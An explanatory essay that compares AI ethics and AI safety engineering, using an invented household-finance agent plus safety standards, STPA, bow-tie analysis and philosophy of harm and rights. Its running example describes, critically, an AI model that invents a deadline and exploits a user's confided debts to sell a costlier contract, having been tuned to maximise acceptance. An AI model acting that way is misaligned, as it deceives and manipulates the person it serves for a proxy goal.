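# Ethical harms and operational safety failures in autonomous AI systems

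## Two ways of describing what goes wrong with AI systems

AI safety and AI ethics are fields of research on how artificial intelligence can do damage and how developers, companies and governments can prevent it. Safety researchers have mostly studied systems that malfunction or escape control, while ethics researchers have mostly studied systems that treat people unjustly, mislead them or weaken their say over their own lives. This division was easier to maintain when most AI systems only produced answers or scores. Companies now sell AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction by taking actions such as sending messages, running code or spending money. An agent can manipulate its user into a purchase, become hard to do without, or act faster than anyone can check. Ethicists have long discussed manipulation, dependence and the loss of human oversight as ethical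 harms. The question is whether developers should also handle them as safety failures, as a carmaker would a faulty brake, by analysing hazards, setting limits, deciding in advance when to stop the system, and reporting incidents.

### One contract, described twice

In an invented case, a company sells a household-finance assistant by subscription. The assistant has access to the user's bank account, email and bills. It advises her on spending, pays bills below a limit she sets, and negotiates with the agents that energy suppliers, insurers and phone companies run.

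The assistant recommends that its user replace her £71-a-month energy tariff with a new contract at £96 a month, fixed for 24 months, because prices may rise. When she hesitates, it writes that the offer ends at midnight, although the supplier's agent has already confirmed that the same offer will be open next week. It also brings up the winter when she fell behind on her heating bill, which she had mentioned months earlier while asking for help. She agrees, and the assistant signs the contract. Prices don't change, and over two years she pays £600 more than she would have on the old tariff. Nobody at the company told the assistant to lie, but the developer had tuned it to increase the share of recommendations that users accept, and messages about deadlines and old worries increase that share.

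An ethicist would begin with how the assistant treated her. It gave her a false deadline, depriving her of a fact she needed to decide, and in its reminder it used something she had confided to pressure her. The ethicist would object even if energy prices had doubled and the contract had saved her money. The ethicist would also ask whether the developer, the supplier, or both owe her an explanation.

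A safety engineer would start with the £600 loss and work backwards through the conditions that made it possible. The training target rewarded acceptance. The user could commit herself for two years with one tap. No software compared the assistant's claims with the supplier's messages, and nobody at the company was watching for a jump in contracts that cost users more than the ones they replaced. The engineer could change and test each of these conditions, and would soon ask how many other users had signed. At this stage, it might matter little whether the loss came from pressure or from a misplaced decimal point in the tariff, since a compulsory two-day wait before any long contract could catch both.

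### Where the two fields came from

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces both fields to the ethics of technology, the social study of science, and safety engineering. It dates their formation to the mid-2010s, when organisations were putting AI systems to practical use. AI safety began with alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as people intend, and inherited the concern of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that a very capable general AI could threaten humanity's existence. Critics objected that this early community was ideologically narrow and paid too little attention to AI's effects on society. The field has since widened to include technical work on governance and system safety, which looks for the causes of accidents in the whole system of people, organisations and machines.

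AI ethics grew out of research on how algorithms affect society, and it gained influence when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. It centers on principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, and gives particular weight to the experience of affected communities.

The fields also focus on different time frames. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers and found that ethics researchers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers had mainly tried to anticipate risks from future AI capabilities. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but they seldom worked together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measured this separation across more than 6,000 papers.

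The two fields also tend to favor different kinds of evidence. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value research on human subjects less, and qualitative and participatory studies were more established in AI ethics. In the energy contract case, a safety team would probably test the assistant on thousands of simulated customers to measure how often it gave false deadlines. An ethics researcher would be more likely to interview people who had signed, which might reveal a kind of pressure that nobody had thought to measure.

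These are tendencies, and plenty of work doesn't follow them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists safety as one value in an ethical taxonomy, next to privacy, accuracy and trust. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) leaves out bias and privacy, which the first edition covered, but includes a section on risks to human autonomy, which many readers would consider an ethical topic.

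### The basic terms

A *harm* is a setback to someone's health, property, interests or surroundings. The harm in the energy contract is financial. A *wrong* is a failure to give someone the treatment they are owed, and it can occur even when they end up no worse off. *Ethical harm* covers damage to autonomy, dignity, fair treatment or relationships, and includes wrongs that leave no measurable injury.

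A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. In the invented case, the hazard is that the assistant can sign long contracts and its training rewards it for winning consent. This hazard is present every evening, including those when the user loses nothing.

*Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Suppose the company has 100,000 subscribers and one in 200 of them signs a contract like this in a given year. Then 500 people lose £600 each, £300,000 in all, and the expected loss per subscriber is £3. A fault that cost ten subscribers £30,000 each would produce the same expected loss, although it could ruin those ten households. Engineers therefore usually consider likelihood and severity separately as well as together. The calculation also leaves out the deception, so anyone who wants to count it has to add it as a further kind of severity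 or consider it separately.

Here, an *operational safety problem* means a hazard that people identify, measure, limit and control while building and running a system they have the power to stop. For the assistant, that could mean testing how often it invents deadlines, setting a maximum rate, and suspending its power to sign whenever the rate exceeds that maximum. Safety engineers have an older, stricter vocabulary based on loss, which restricts what they call a failure.

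### What changes when a system acts

If a chatbot had recommended the same contract, the user would still have had to find the supplier's website, read the terms and sign. At any of those steps, she might have noticed the exit fee or decided not to continue. The agent removes those steps, which is a large part of what she pays for. Errors also cascade when an agent works through several steps, as Mitchell and colleagues note. A misread tariff leads to a bad comparison, then to a signed contract, then to a monthly payment that leaves too little in the account for the rent.

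Developers often rely on the user's approval as the last check before the assistant transfers money. When the assistant also writes the messages leading up to that approval, it can persuade the user to approve, so the check is no longer independent of the assistant. For example, a confirmation button would have done little to protect a user who believed she had only until midnight to act.

When agents from different companies coordinate, the causes of a failure are spread over several owners. The assistant's developer can inspect the assistant and the supplier can inspect its sales agent, but both might find their software working as designed, because the trouble arose in an exchange of messages that no person read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, defines an agent's *action space* as everything it can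 reach through its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. The household assistant's action space includes a bank account, a mailbox and other companies' agents, whereas a chatbot with no tools can reach only the person reading its replies.

### Levels of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues adapted an earlier scale to sort agents into five levels, based on how much the AI model controls how the surrounding program runs. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the invented assistant.

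| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | A household-finance version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything | Summarises the month's spending |
| Router | Which of several ready-made paths to take | How each path works | Sorts a new bill into "pay" or "ask the user" |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | Which functions to carry out | Fills in the payee, amount and date of a payment |
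| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to go on | Which functions exist | Compares tariffs, bargains with a supplier's agent, signs, sets up the payment |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, and it writes and runs new code | Nothing | Writes and runs a program to open a credit account, a function that nobody gave it |

The household-finance assistant is a multi-step agent. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people grow as users cede control, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. The threshold for full autonomy is less clear than the table suggests. Coding agents already routinely write and run new code, which would put them in the bottom row, the fully autonomous level. But in their text, Mitchell and colleagues reserve full autonomy for systems that can write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding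 agent that must ask permission for each command does not meet that description. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, holds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

The survey also distinguishes an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it acts without its user, from its capability, meaning how well it performs on tests. Capability has risen very fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take a human expert. It updated its results in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion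 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent runs alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The results are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Faisal reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. According to OpenAI's own figures, cited in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. A household-finance assistant needs to handle tasks with checkable results, such as paying a bill on time, as well as tasks that mostly lack them, such as advising someone whether to fix her energy price for two years.

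Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much freedom people gave agents built on its models in late 2025 and early 2026. In its coding agent, Claude Code, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within about three months. In a wider sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Both percentages come from an AI model that classified each action in isolation. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering and no more than a few percent were finance, so the sample is a poor guide to agents that handle household money.

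### Three meanings of "merging"

A proposal to merge ethical harms and safety failures may mean any of three things. The first is a single definition, in which "safety" covers ethical harms too. The false deadline would then be a safety failure even if the contract had saved the user money. The second is a single set of procedures. Companies would put manipulation or dependence through the same hazard analysis, thresholds, stop conditions and incident reports that they use for other dangerous faults, whatever the harm was called. The third is a single research community, with shared conferences, funding, training and standards of evidence.

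Someone can accept one of these without accepting the others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh draw a similar but not identical distinction between bridging the two fields' communities, their worldviews and their problems. They argue for working on shared problems but are more guarded about bringing the communities and worldviews closer together. They say this may not be feasible, or even desirable, since separate groups can pursue lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute.

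Other combinations are just as coherent. A consumer lawyer might insist that the assistant's developer log every invented deadline as an incident, but object to calling the deception a safety failure because she wants a court, not an engineer, to decide what the company owed its customer. A research director might accept a definition of safety that includes deception, but refuse to put ethicists and engineers in one institute because she suspects the larger group would decide what counts as evidence.

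## What safety engineering counts as a failure

Engineers usually define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Under this definition, a safe system may still carry some risk, and a system may treat its user badly without being unsafe. Whether the false midnight deadline in the energy contract was a safety failure therefore depends on which setbacks count as harm and how much risk people will accept.

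### The harms in the standards

Much of safety engineering's vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as a controller that shuts down an overheating boiler. Its volume of definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of people" and also includes damage to property and the environment.

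IEC took that wording from a 1999 guide for people who write safety standards. The revised guide, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), omits the word "physical". Depression fits the newer wording more easily. But "physical" may have applied only to "injury", in which case mental illness would count as damage to health in both versions.

The user's £600 loss is harder to classify. By damage to property, engineers usually mean physical damage to equipment or buildings, which a valid but expensive contract does not cause. Neither wording covers deception. Under the standard definition, the energy contract probably involves no safety failure unless the extra £25 a month leaves the user unable to heat her home and she falls ill.

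### From hazard to acceptable risk

Suppose instead that the assistant sometimes leaves an electricity bill unpaid, and that one subscriber keeps an oxygen machine at home. This threatens someone's health, so an engineer can apply the procedure in the ISO/IEC guide using its terms as defined.

The engineer begins by listing the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and then the intended use and any misuse that ordinary human behaviour makes predictable, such as tapping "approve" without reading. Next, the engineer identifies hazards across the product's whole life, from starting a subscription to cancelling it. For example, if a user cancels an assistant that had been paying their bills, the bills might go unpaid.

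In risk analysis, the next step, the engineer estimates how bad the harm would be and how probable it is. The engineer bases the probability on exposure to the hazard, the chance that a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For example, a household without an assistant has a fair chance of avoiding a power cut because the supplier sends warnings first. An assistant that reads the user's email and files those warnings away reduces that chance.

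Finally, the engineer compares the estimated risk with the level people will tolerate. If the risk is too high, the engineer changes the system and repeats the assessment. ISO/IEC rank the possible changes. Designing the hazard out comes first, for example by leaving electricity on a direct debit that the assistant can't cancel. Guards, such as an independent alarm when a bill is ten days late, come second. Information for users, such as a sentence in the terms of service, comes last because people may not follow it.

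The guide ties the tolerable level to "the current values of society", cost and what is technically achievable, rather than to a calculation, and advises reviewing it as technology improves. Under IEC 61508, the lowest rate of dangerous failure that a developer may claim for a single system in continuous operation is one in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. But the IEC concedes that it is generally impossible to quantify the probability of systematic failures, which come from flaws in specification or design rather than wear. A false deadline that results from training is a systematic failure. Testers can count how often it appears among simulated customers, but real customers may differ, and the next update to the model may change the rate.

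Stopping a system doesn't always make it safe. IEC 61508 notes that some equipment is safe only under continuous control. If the company suspends the finance assistant on the day the rent is due, the user may miss the payment. A sensible stop condition would block new contracts and let scheduled payments continue.

In many industries, before a system goes into service, its developers make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. If an AI assistant had a safety case for paying household bills, a regulator could learn little from it about whether the assistant should negotiate contracts.

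The argument can also come too late to be useful. Nancy Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, cites the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report concluded that the people assuring the aircraft's safety had concentrated on showing that it was safe, when they should have looked for what might make it unsafe.

### Why working parts can make an unsafe system

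A system can cause an accident even when every part is working. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that immobilised any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device immobilised the rental cars, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks dragged them away.

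Engineers call safety an *emergent property* because it arises from the way parts interact. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI. They argue that nobody can call a system safe after examining only the data its model uses, because its safety also depends on its users and setting.

The interacting parts include people. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands while operators were restarting it after maintenance. They were warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Scientists had once shown this, but the pellets' composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The liquid reacted and gave off gas. A protection system then closed the outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the exhaust, but this trapped the gas. The operators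 saw fluctuating pressure, which they expected during a restart, and added heat because the reactor seemed slow to start. Their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising.

Leveson asks why the operators' actions made sense to them, rather than simply blaming them. She traces the causes of the explosion from their training and instruments back to how management handled changes and how lightly the regulator inspected.

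### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a management team, acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. It decides what to do next using a *process model*, its current picture of the process. Accidents happen when these control loops fail to keep the system within its safety constraints. This can happen because a part broke, because the process model was wrong, or because the controller had an accurate model but no means of acting on it.

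The energy contract fits this model. The user is a controller because nothing happens until she approves the contract. Her approval button works, but her picture of the offer is false because the assistant, her only source of feedback, has given her a false deadline. The developer controls the assistant through training and sees how many recommendations users accept, but not whether the contracts were worth having. More pressure on users therefore looks to the developer like more good advice.

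STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis built on STAMP. It has four steps:

1. Stakeholders name the losses they want to prevent. Analysts then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses, and turn each hazard into a constraint.
2. Analysts draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back.
3. They examine each control action for ways it could be unsafe: someone omits it, performs it wrongly, or performs it at the wrong time.
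4. They work out scenarios that would explain why each unsafe action might occur.

In STPA, a hazard is a state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions, so analysts can identify hazards without knowing how often those conditions arise. Unlike the ISO and IEC documents, STAMP defines risk by how well controls enforce the constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. This helps with harms that have no record of past frequencies, but it doesn't give a company a figure to compare with a tolerable level of risk.

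### Entering loss of autonomy

Leveson and Thomas define a loss broadly, as losing anything of value to stakeholders that they find unacceptable to lose. Their examples include damage to a reputation and leaks of sensitive information. The definition could also cover a person's loss of control over her own decisions.

The hazards in the analysis would need careful wording. "The assistant undermines the user's autonomy" is a poor hazard because it doesn't describe a condition that anyone could detect. The handbook gives "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" as an example of the same mistake. "The assistant makes decisions for the user" fails because a hazard must be a state that the system should never enter, and making decisions for the user is part of the assistant's job, much as being in the air is part of an aircraft's.

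A usable version would be: "The user is deciding on a contract, and the assistant has given her a false belief about its price, length or deadline." The matching constraint is that the assistant must give her the true terms before she decides. Analysts could then examine the request for approval. The assistant might sign without sending one, send one with a false deadline, or send one too late for her to read it. For each case, they would look for an explanation in the training target, the message checks and the feedback to the developer.

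This captures only part of what philosophers mean by autonomy. It would not cover an assistant that told no lies but wore the user down with true reminders of last winter's debts. Analysts could add a hazard for that, but they would first have to decide how many reminders amount to pressure, and STPA provides no way to decide that.

According to the handbook, managers, regulators or customers may define the losses, so the analysis also depends on who is consulted. A company that asks only its managers might list lost subscriptions and leave out lost autonomy, and the rest of the analysis would be based on that list.

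Leveson and Thomas recommend the same STPA steps for security, privacy and performance, so entering a loss in an STPA table does not by itself make it a safety matter. Rising and Leveson (2018) define safety more broadly, as freedom from "undesired and unplanned loss events", without listing which harms qualify. By that definition, loss of autonomy could be a safety failure wherever stakeholders count it as a loss. A company that deliberately built its assistant to pressure customers could still object that it had planned the result, which would put the loss outside the definition.

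### Trials on machine learning

Machine-learning teams have begun to consider these methods for social and ethical harms. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about STPA and an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, a team lists what each part or step should do and how it could go wrong. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A team analyzing the finance assistant would have to rate the severity of a false deadline on the same scale as that of a power cut.

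The practitioners thought both methods could bring structure to work that was often inconsistent, but the researchers also found that the industry's fast pace posed serious obstacles. The practitioners had just heard the methods explained and were giving their first impressions. Only two of the 30 were software engineers, so the study provides little evidence of how the people who build the systems would respond.

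Rismani and several of the same researchers then applied both methods to text-to-image systems in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). Without detailed information about the main model, they found hazards in the training process, in how several models worked together inside a product, and in how people used it. That would help a company that sells a finance assistant built on another firm's model and can't inspect that model. But neither study showed that finding hazards this way reduced harm to users.

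Even in ordinary engineering, the evidence for STPA is less settled than its developers once suggested. In 2018, Leveson and Thomas wrote that in every comparison, STPA had found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and more. In 2026, Leveson acknowledged that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the most common method in the chemical industry, and that published ones have often used inexperienced STPA teams or very simple systems.

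Others want safety science to play a larger part anyway. Fearnley and Habli report that Roel Dobbe argued in 2022 for applying the field's insights continuously while companies develop and deploy AI.

### How "safety" has widened

Fearnley and Habli describe a change in the word's meaning, using psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of *concept creep*. Haslam used the term for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm, such as bullying. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The word later spread "horizontally" to new kinds of cases, such as behavior among adults at work and in online messages, and "vertically" to milder ones, such as unintentional or single acts.

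Fearnley and Habli measure the change in AI against the engineering definition, which covers harms to health, property and the environment. They find movement in both directions.

| Direction | What "safety" has come to include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Systemic injustice | Biased decisions about jobs or loans; AI-made propaganda that weakens trust in elections |
| Horizontal | Existential risk | A superintelligent system takes control of infrastructure or weapons |
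| Vertical | Psychological deterioration | Conversations with a chatbot that worsen anxiety or depression |
| Vertical | Reduced emotional wellbeing | Social media feeds that encourage compulsive use |

They attribute the change partly to the technology. Older nuclear plants had well-defined boundaries and known ways of failing, whereas a chatbot can adapt its replies to one person's weaknesses and reach millions of people. They don't judge whether the widening is good overall. It can lead companies to state more precisely which harms a safety case covers, but it has also contributed to disputes within the field.

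How far the concept of safety has crept depends on which definition one starts from. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that engineers have other definitions, and in the STPA tradition, losses could already include the loss of anything that stakeholders value. Someone who started from STPA would see less creep and more of a choice between two engineering traditions.

### The York proposal

Fearnley and colleagues at the University of York, including Habli, propose widening safety assessments to include psychological harm but not systemic harm, meaning damage to institutions, groups or social conditions that nobody can trace to a single event or victim. They treat safe AI as a subset of ethical AI.

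They have a practical reason for excluding systemic harm. It develops slowly and indirectly, and political decisions, culture and the economy affect it, so a risk assessor can't easily identify it, estimate it or say when it is acceptable. They also worry that including it would make safety engineering responsible for preventing almost every undesirable outcome. They quote the technology journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared this to asking the US workplace-safety agency to also prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers.

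They argue that psychological harm is different because AI systems already cause it in identifiable ways and specialists have tools for assessing it. In 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot about households led by grandparents, and it told the user to die. Harm can also reach people other than the user. Researchers who studied Dora, an automated system that holds telephone consultations with British patients, warned that it might take all the easy cases and leave clinicians to burn out on the hard ones. The legal precedent comes from social media, where Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

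Their definition of psychological harm includes passing frustration, sadness and anger as well as mental illness, because they want to capture what users experience and not only what a doctor would diagnose. The threshold for calling a system unsafe is separate and depends on whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose 2,000 subscribers feel briefly upset in one year when the finance assistant accurately tells them they are overspending, and three have panic attacks after it wrongly tells them they face eviction. All 2,003 have suffered psychological harm by this definition, but the company could reasonably accept the first risk and treat the second as a safety failure.

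The York draft describes the traditional concern as physical harm, but Fearnley and Habli's later paper includes trauma and other severe psychological injury in the traditional definition. By that definition, the proposal is a smaller change than it first appears, because it mainly lowers a threshold that engineers already had.

### A bow-tie for a false eviction warning

To show that existing methods can handle psychological harm, the York group drew a *bow-tie diagram* for abusive chatbot replies. This kind of diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and reactive controls go between the event and its consequences.

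The central event for the finance assistant could be telling a user late one evening that she is about to lose her home, when her landlord has only sent a routine rent reminder.

One cause, on the left, is that the assistant misread the landlord's email. A preventive control would make it quote the sentence that mentions eviction, and block the warning if there were none. Another cause is training that rewarded messages for getting a quick response, which alarming messages do. The developer could remove that reward, and testers could try to provoke false alarms with harmless letters. A third might be that nobody at the company monitors messages about housing. An employee could approve every eviction warning before it goes out.

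On the right, the mildest consequence is a sleepless night, which a quick correction quoting the landlord would shorten. A user with an anxiety disorder might become seriously ill, so the message should offer a way to reach a person immediately, and the company should follow up with anyone who received a false warning. The user might also take out an expensive loan to pay a debt she doesn't owe. The assistant could hold any new loan for two days to give the correction time to arrive.

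More detailed bow-ties include *escalation factors*, conditions that weaken a control. For example, staff who approve warnings may rush at the end of the month, when rent is due, so the company would need extra reviewers then or a limit on how many warnings each person handles.

The diagram gives the company a list of controls to assign and test, but it is less good at showing loops. If the user is too frightened to open the assistant's messages, the assistant may respond to her silence with stronger ones, which frighten her more. A consequence on the right of the diagram has then become a cause on the left. Leveson classes bow-ties among the tools for finding failures, and an STPA control diagram would make this loop easier to see.

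### Does the line hold?

The York group's line works best as a description of what safety engineers can do today. A company could give a distress questionnaire to users who received false eviction warnings and compare their answers with those of other users. It would find it much harder to measure how much one finance assistant had contributed to a general loss of trust in banks.

However, this difference is one of degree and may not last. Pollution can also build up slowly and affect people nobody can individually identify, yet engineers have brought environmental damage into safety assessments. The York group cite the engineers' collaboration with outside specialists as a model for handling psychological harm, and it could also be a model for handling some systemic harms.

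Other cases fall on both sides of the line. If the assistant regularly obtains worse tariffs for people in poorer districts, the pattern is a systemic harm, but a subscriber who discovers it may feel angry and humiliated, which is psychological harm. Fearnley and colleagues mention the likely distress of people whom automated systems had denied care or falsely accused of owing money. If discrimination enters a safety assessment only through the distress of those who notice it, a company could improve its results by keeping people from noticing.

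The York scheme also handles financial losses awkwardly, because it classes economic harms as ethical rather than safety-related. The user's irritation at a badly timed message would count as a safety-related harm, though an acceptable one, while the £600 she lost on the energy contract would not. A safety team might then have authority over the eviction warning but not over the overpriced contract, even though the same two-day wait could limit the damage from both.

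The proposal treats manipulation even more narrowly, as a source of psychological harm. A questionnaire would detect no distress in a user who believed the false deadline, signed in time and felt relieved. If energy prices then doubled, she wouldn't have lost any money either.

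## The difference between harming people and wronging them

Many people would say that the company wronged the user with its false deadline even if she ended up richer and happier. To explain this, philosophers have to define harm more precisely and say how someone can wrong people without harming them.

### Worse off than what?

A setback has to be measured against a baseline, and the dominant approach in philosophy is to use what would have happened otherwise. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) defends a version in which an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur, meaning the one most like ours, than she is as a result of it. If the assistant pays a credit-card bill late and the bank charges £12, the comparison is with a month in which it paid on time and little else changed.

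This *counterfactual comparative account* gives odd results when a second misfortune would have caused the same loss as the first. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines Batman dying of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the heart attack seems to do him no harm. Hanna replies that it is still *pro tanto* harmful (harmful in some respect), because it hurts and because it and the cannonball together deprive Batman of his future. Similarly, if the assistant sends £2,000 to a fraudster an hour before another thief would have taken it, the company should still record the payment.

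In another case, from Alastair Norcross, a man chokes a philosopher in a rage, but would have dismembered him without anger-management training. Simply comparing the choking with what would otherwise have happened makes it a benefit. Hanna avoids this result by comparing a free act with a world where the person performs no act of that type. He defines the type by the person's basic intention, which here is to hurt someone. A developer might similarly argue that its new assistant steers users into deals costing £10 a month too much, but the old one would have cost them £25. Hanna's revision would answer this argument because the developer chose to release the product. Applying it to the assistant would require deciding whether software has intentions and acts freely.

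Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), argue that autonomous systems need a formal definition of harm because they lack people's informal understanding of it. Under their definition, an action harms a person if the outcome is worse for her than a default, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. People may disagree about the default. Suppose an AI assistant renews a user's home insurance for £420. It could have found the same cover for £380, but without an assistant she would have let her old policy renew at £470. The assistant harmed her if the default is the £380 policy, but not if it is the £470 renewal.

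LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a more general objection from the philosopher Adam Wingårdh. Wingårdh argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim wouldn't have been. For example, the £600 loss on the energy contract depends on assuming that the user would have kept her old tariff for two years, when she might have signed a worse contract the following week. Safety teams can still measure losses, but they have to choose a baseline and state it.

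### Wrongs without harm

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into someone's home, without damaging the lock, to take a nap in their bed. He brings clean pyjamas and a hairnet and leaves no trace. The nap clearly wrongs the owner without harming them. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses the case as a challenge to the view that an act wrongs someone by going against one of their interests.

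David Owens tries to preserve the link between wronging people and harming their interests by proposing that people have an interest in the moral rules themselves. For example, they have an interest in its being wrong for others to use their property without consent. Healey objects that this assumes what it should explain. If someone claimed that singing a nursery rhyme wronged a person on another continent because that person had an "interest" in silence, we would want to know how the singing made that person's life worse.

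Healey proposes instead that people's interests shape the rules, but that breaking a rule can wrong someone without setting back her interests. An owner's interests in privacy and autonomy give her good reason to reject a rule that would let strangers use her bed whenever they liked. She can therefore expect strangers to stay out, and anyone who ignores that expectation wrongs her, even if it does her no harm.

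*Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2021) separates privacy harms from privacy violations and argues that each can occur without the other. If an employee of a finance company read a subscriber's bank statements out of curiosity and told nobody, and the subscriber never found out, the employee would have violated her privacy without harming her. If a display fault convinced her that a stranger was reading her statements when nobody was, the distress would harm her even though nobody had violated her privacy.

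One could close the gap between harming and wronging by counting control over one's own affairs as an interest in itself, which would make the nap and the snooping harms. Healey has some sympathy with this view but doubts that such an interest underlies every harmless wrong. Safety engineers would also face the practical problem of rating the severity of a loss that the victim may never notice.

### Why a right limits trade-offs

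The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) describes a right as an entitlement, which may be an entitlement that other people do something or refrain from doing it. Robert Nozick described rights as constraints on how people may pursue their goals. Such constraints are awkward to include in a risk-benefit analysis, which assigns a monetary value to every outcome, including death, and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. Sven Ove Hansson's entry on risk in the same encyclopedia gives the example of a person who accepts a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $400 and is therefore taken to value a life at $4 million.

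Suppose a company's false deadlines lead 1,000 subscribers to switch to cheaper tariffs, saving £50 each, and lead another 50 into contracts that cost them £600 each. The gains come to £50,000 and the losses to £30,000, a net benefit of £20,000. The reference entry *Risk Ethics* notes that under this kind of reasoning, a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another. But if subscribers have a right not to be deceived about contracts, some people's savings can't justify lying to others, and the company has wronged all 1,050 subscribers, including those who saved money.

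Adding up expected deaths can also conflict with fairness. Hansson compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each. Minimising expected deaths favours the first option, with 0.9 expected deaths rather than 1, although many people would think it fairer to spread the risk. Safety engineers can avoid this result by capping the risk to any individual, which works rather like a right.

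Rights theories have their own difficulty with risk. Smith (2024) writes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept a right against being exposed to a risk of harm, but that spelling it out leads to notorious puzzles. Taken strictly, the right would forbid driving in any town where other people live. Limiting it to risks above a minimum probability might avoid this, but Nozick pointed out that the rights tradition sets no such minimum for the size of a harm, since it holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights.

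Hansson suggests that the right can give way when people exchange risks on fair terms, as drivers do when each exposes the others to danger. Rumbold argues that some kinds of rights may give way more easily than others. Rights can therefore permit some trade-offs, and deciding which ones may require the same estimates of probability and benefit that engineers use. The false deadlines would still be hard to defend as a fair exchange, because subscribers are not allowed to deceive the company in return.

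### An ethics case in the form of a safety case

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue for treating safety as a subset of ethics because avoiding harm is one of several ethical concerns. Safety concerns are therefore ethical concerns, but not every ethical concern is a safety concern.

PRAISE, an ethics assurance argument, follows the form of a safety case, including its division into smaller claims and a standard notation for drawing them. Its main claim is that using the system for a stated purpose, in a stated setting, is ethically acceptable, whereas a safety case claims that the system is acceptably safe. "Ethically acceptable" here means that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The test concerns which objections would be reasonable, so neither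 one angry customer nor a good satisfaction score settles whether the claim is true.

Three supporting arguments deal with benefits, harms and autonomy. For the harms argument, the team determines the kind, likelihood and severity of each hazard, much as in ordinary hazard analysis. The autonomy argument uses different criteria. The system must not deceive people or unduly nudge or coerce them, and it should respond to considerations they would endorse. People should be able to give informed consent and to stop the system. A false deadline would count against the claim that the system does not deceive people, regardless of its effect on the user's bills.

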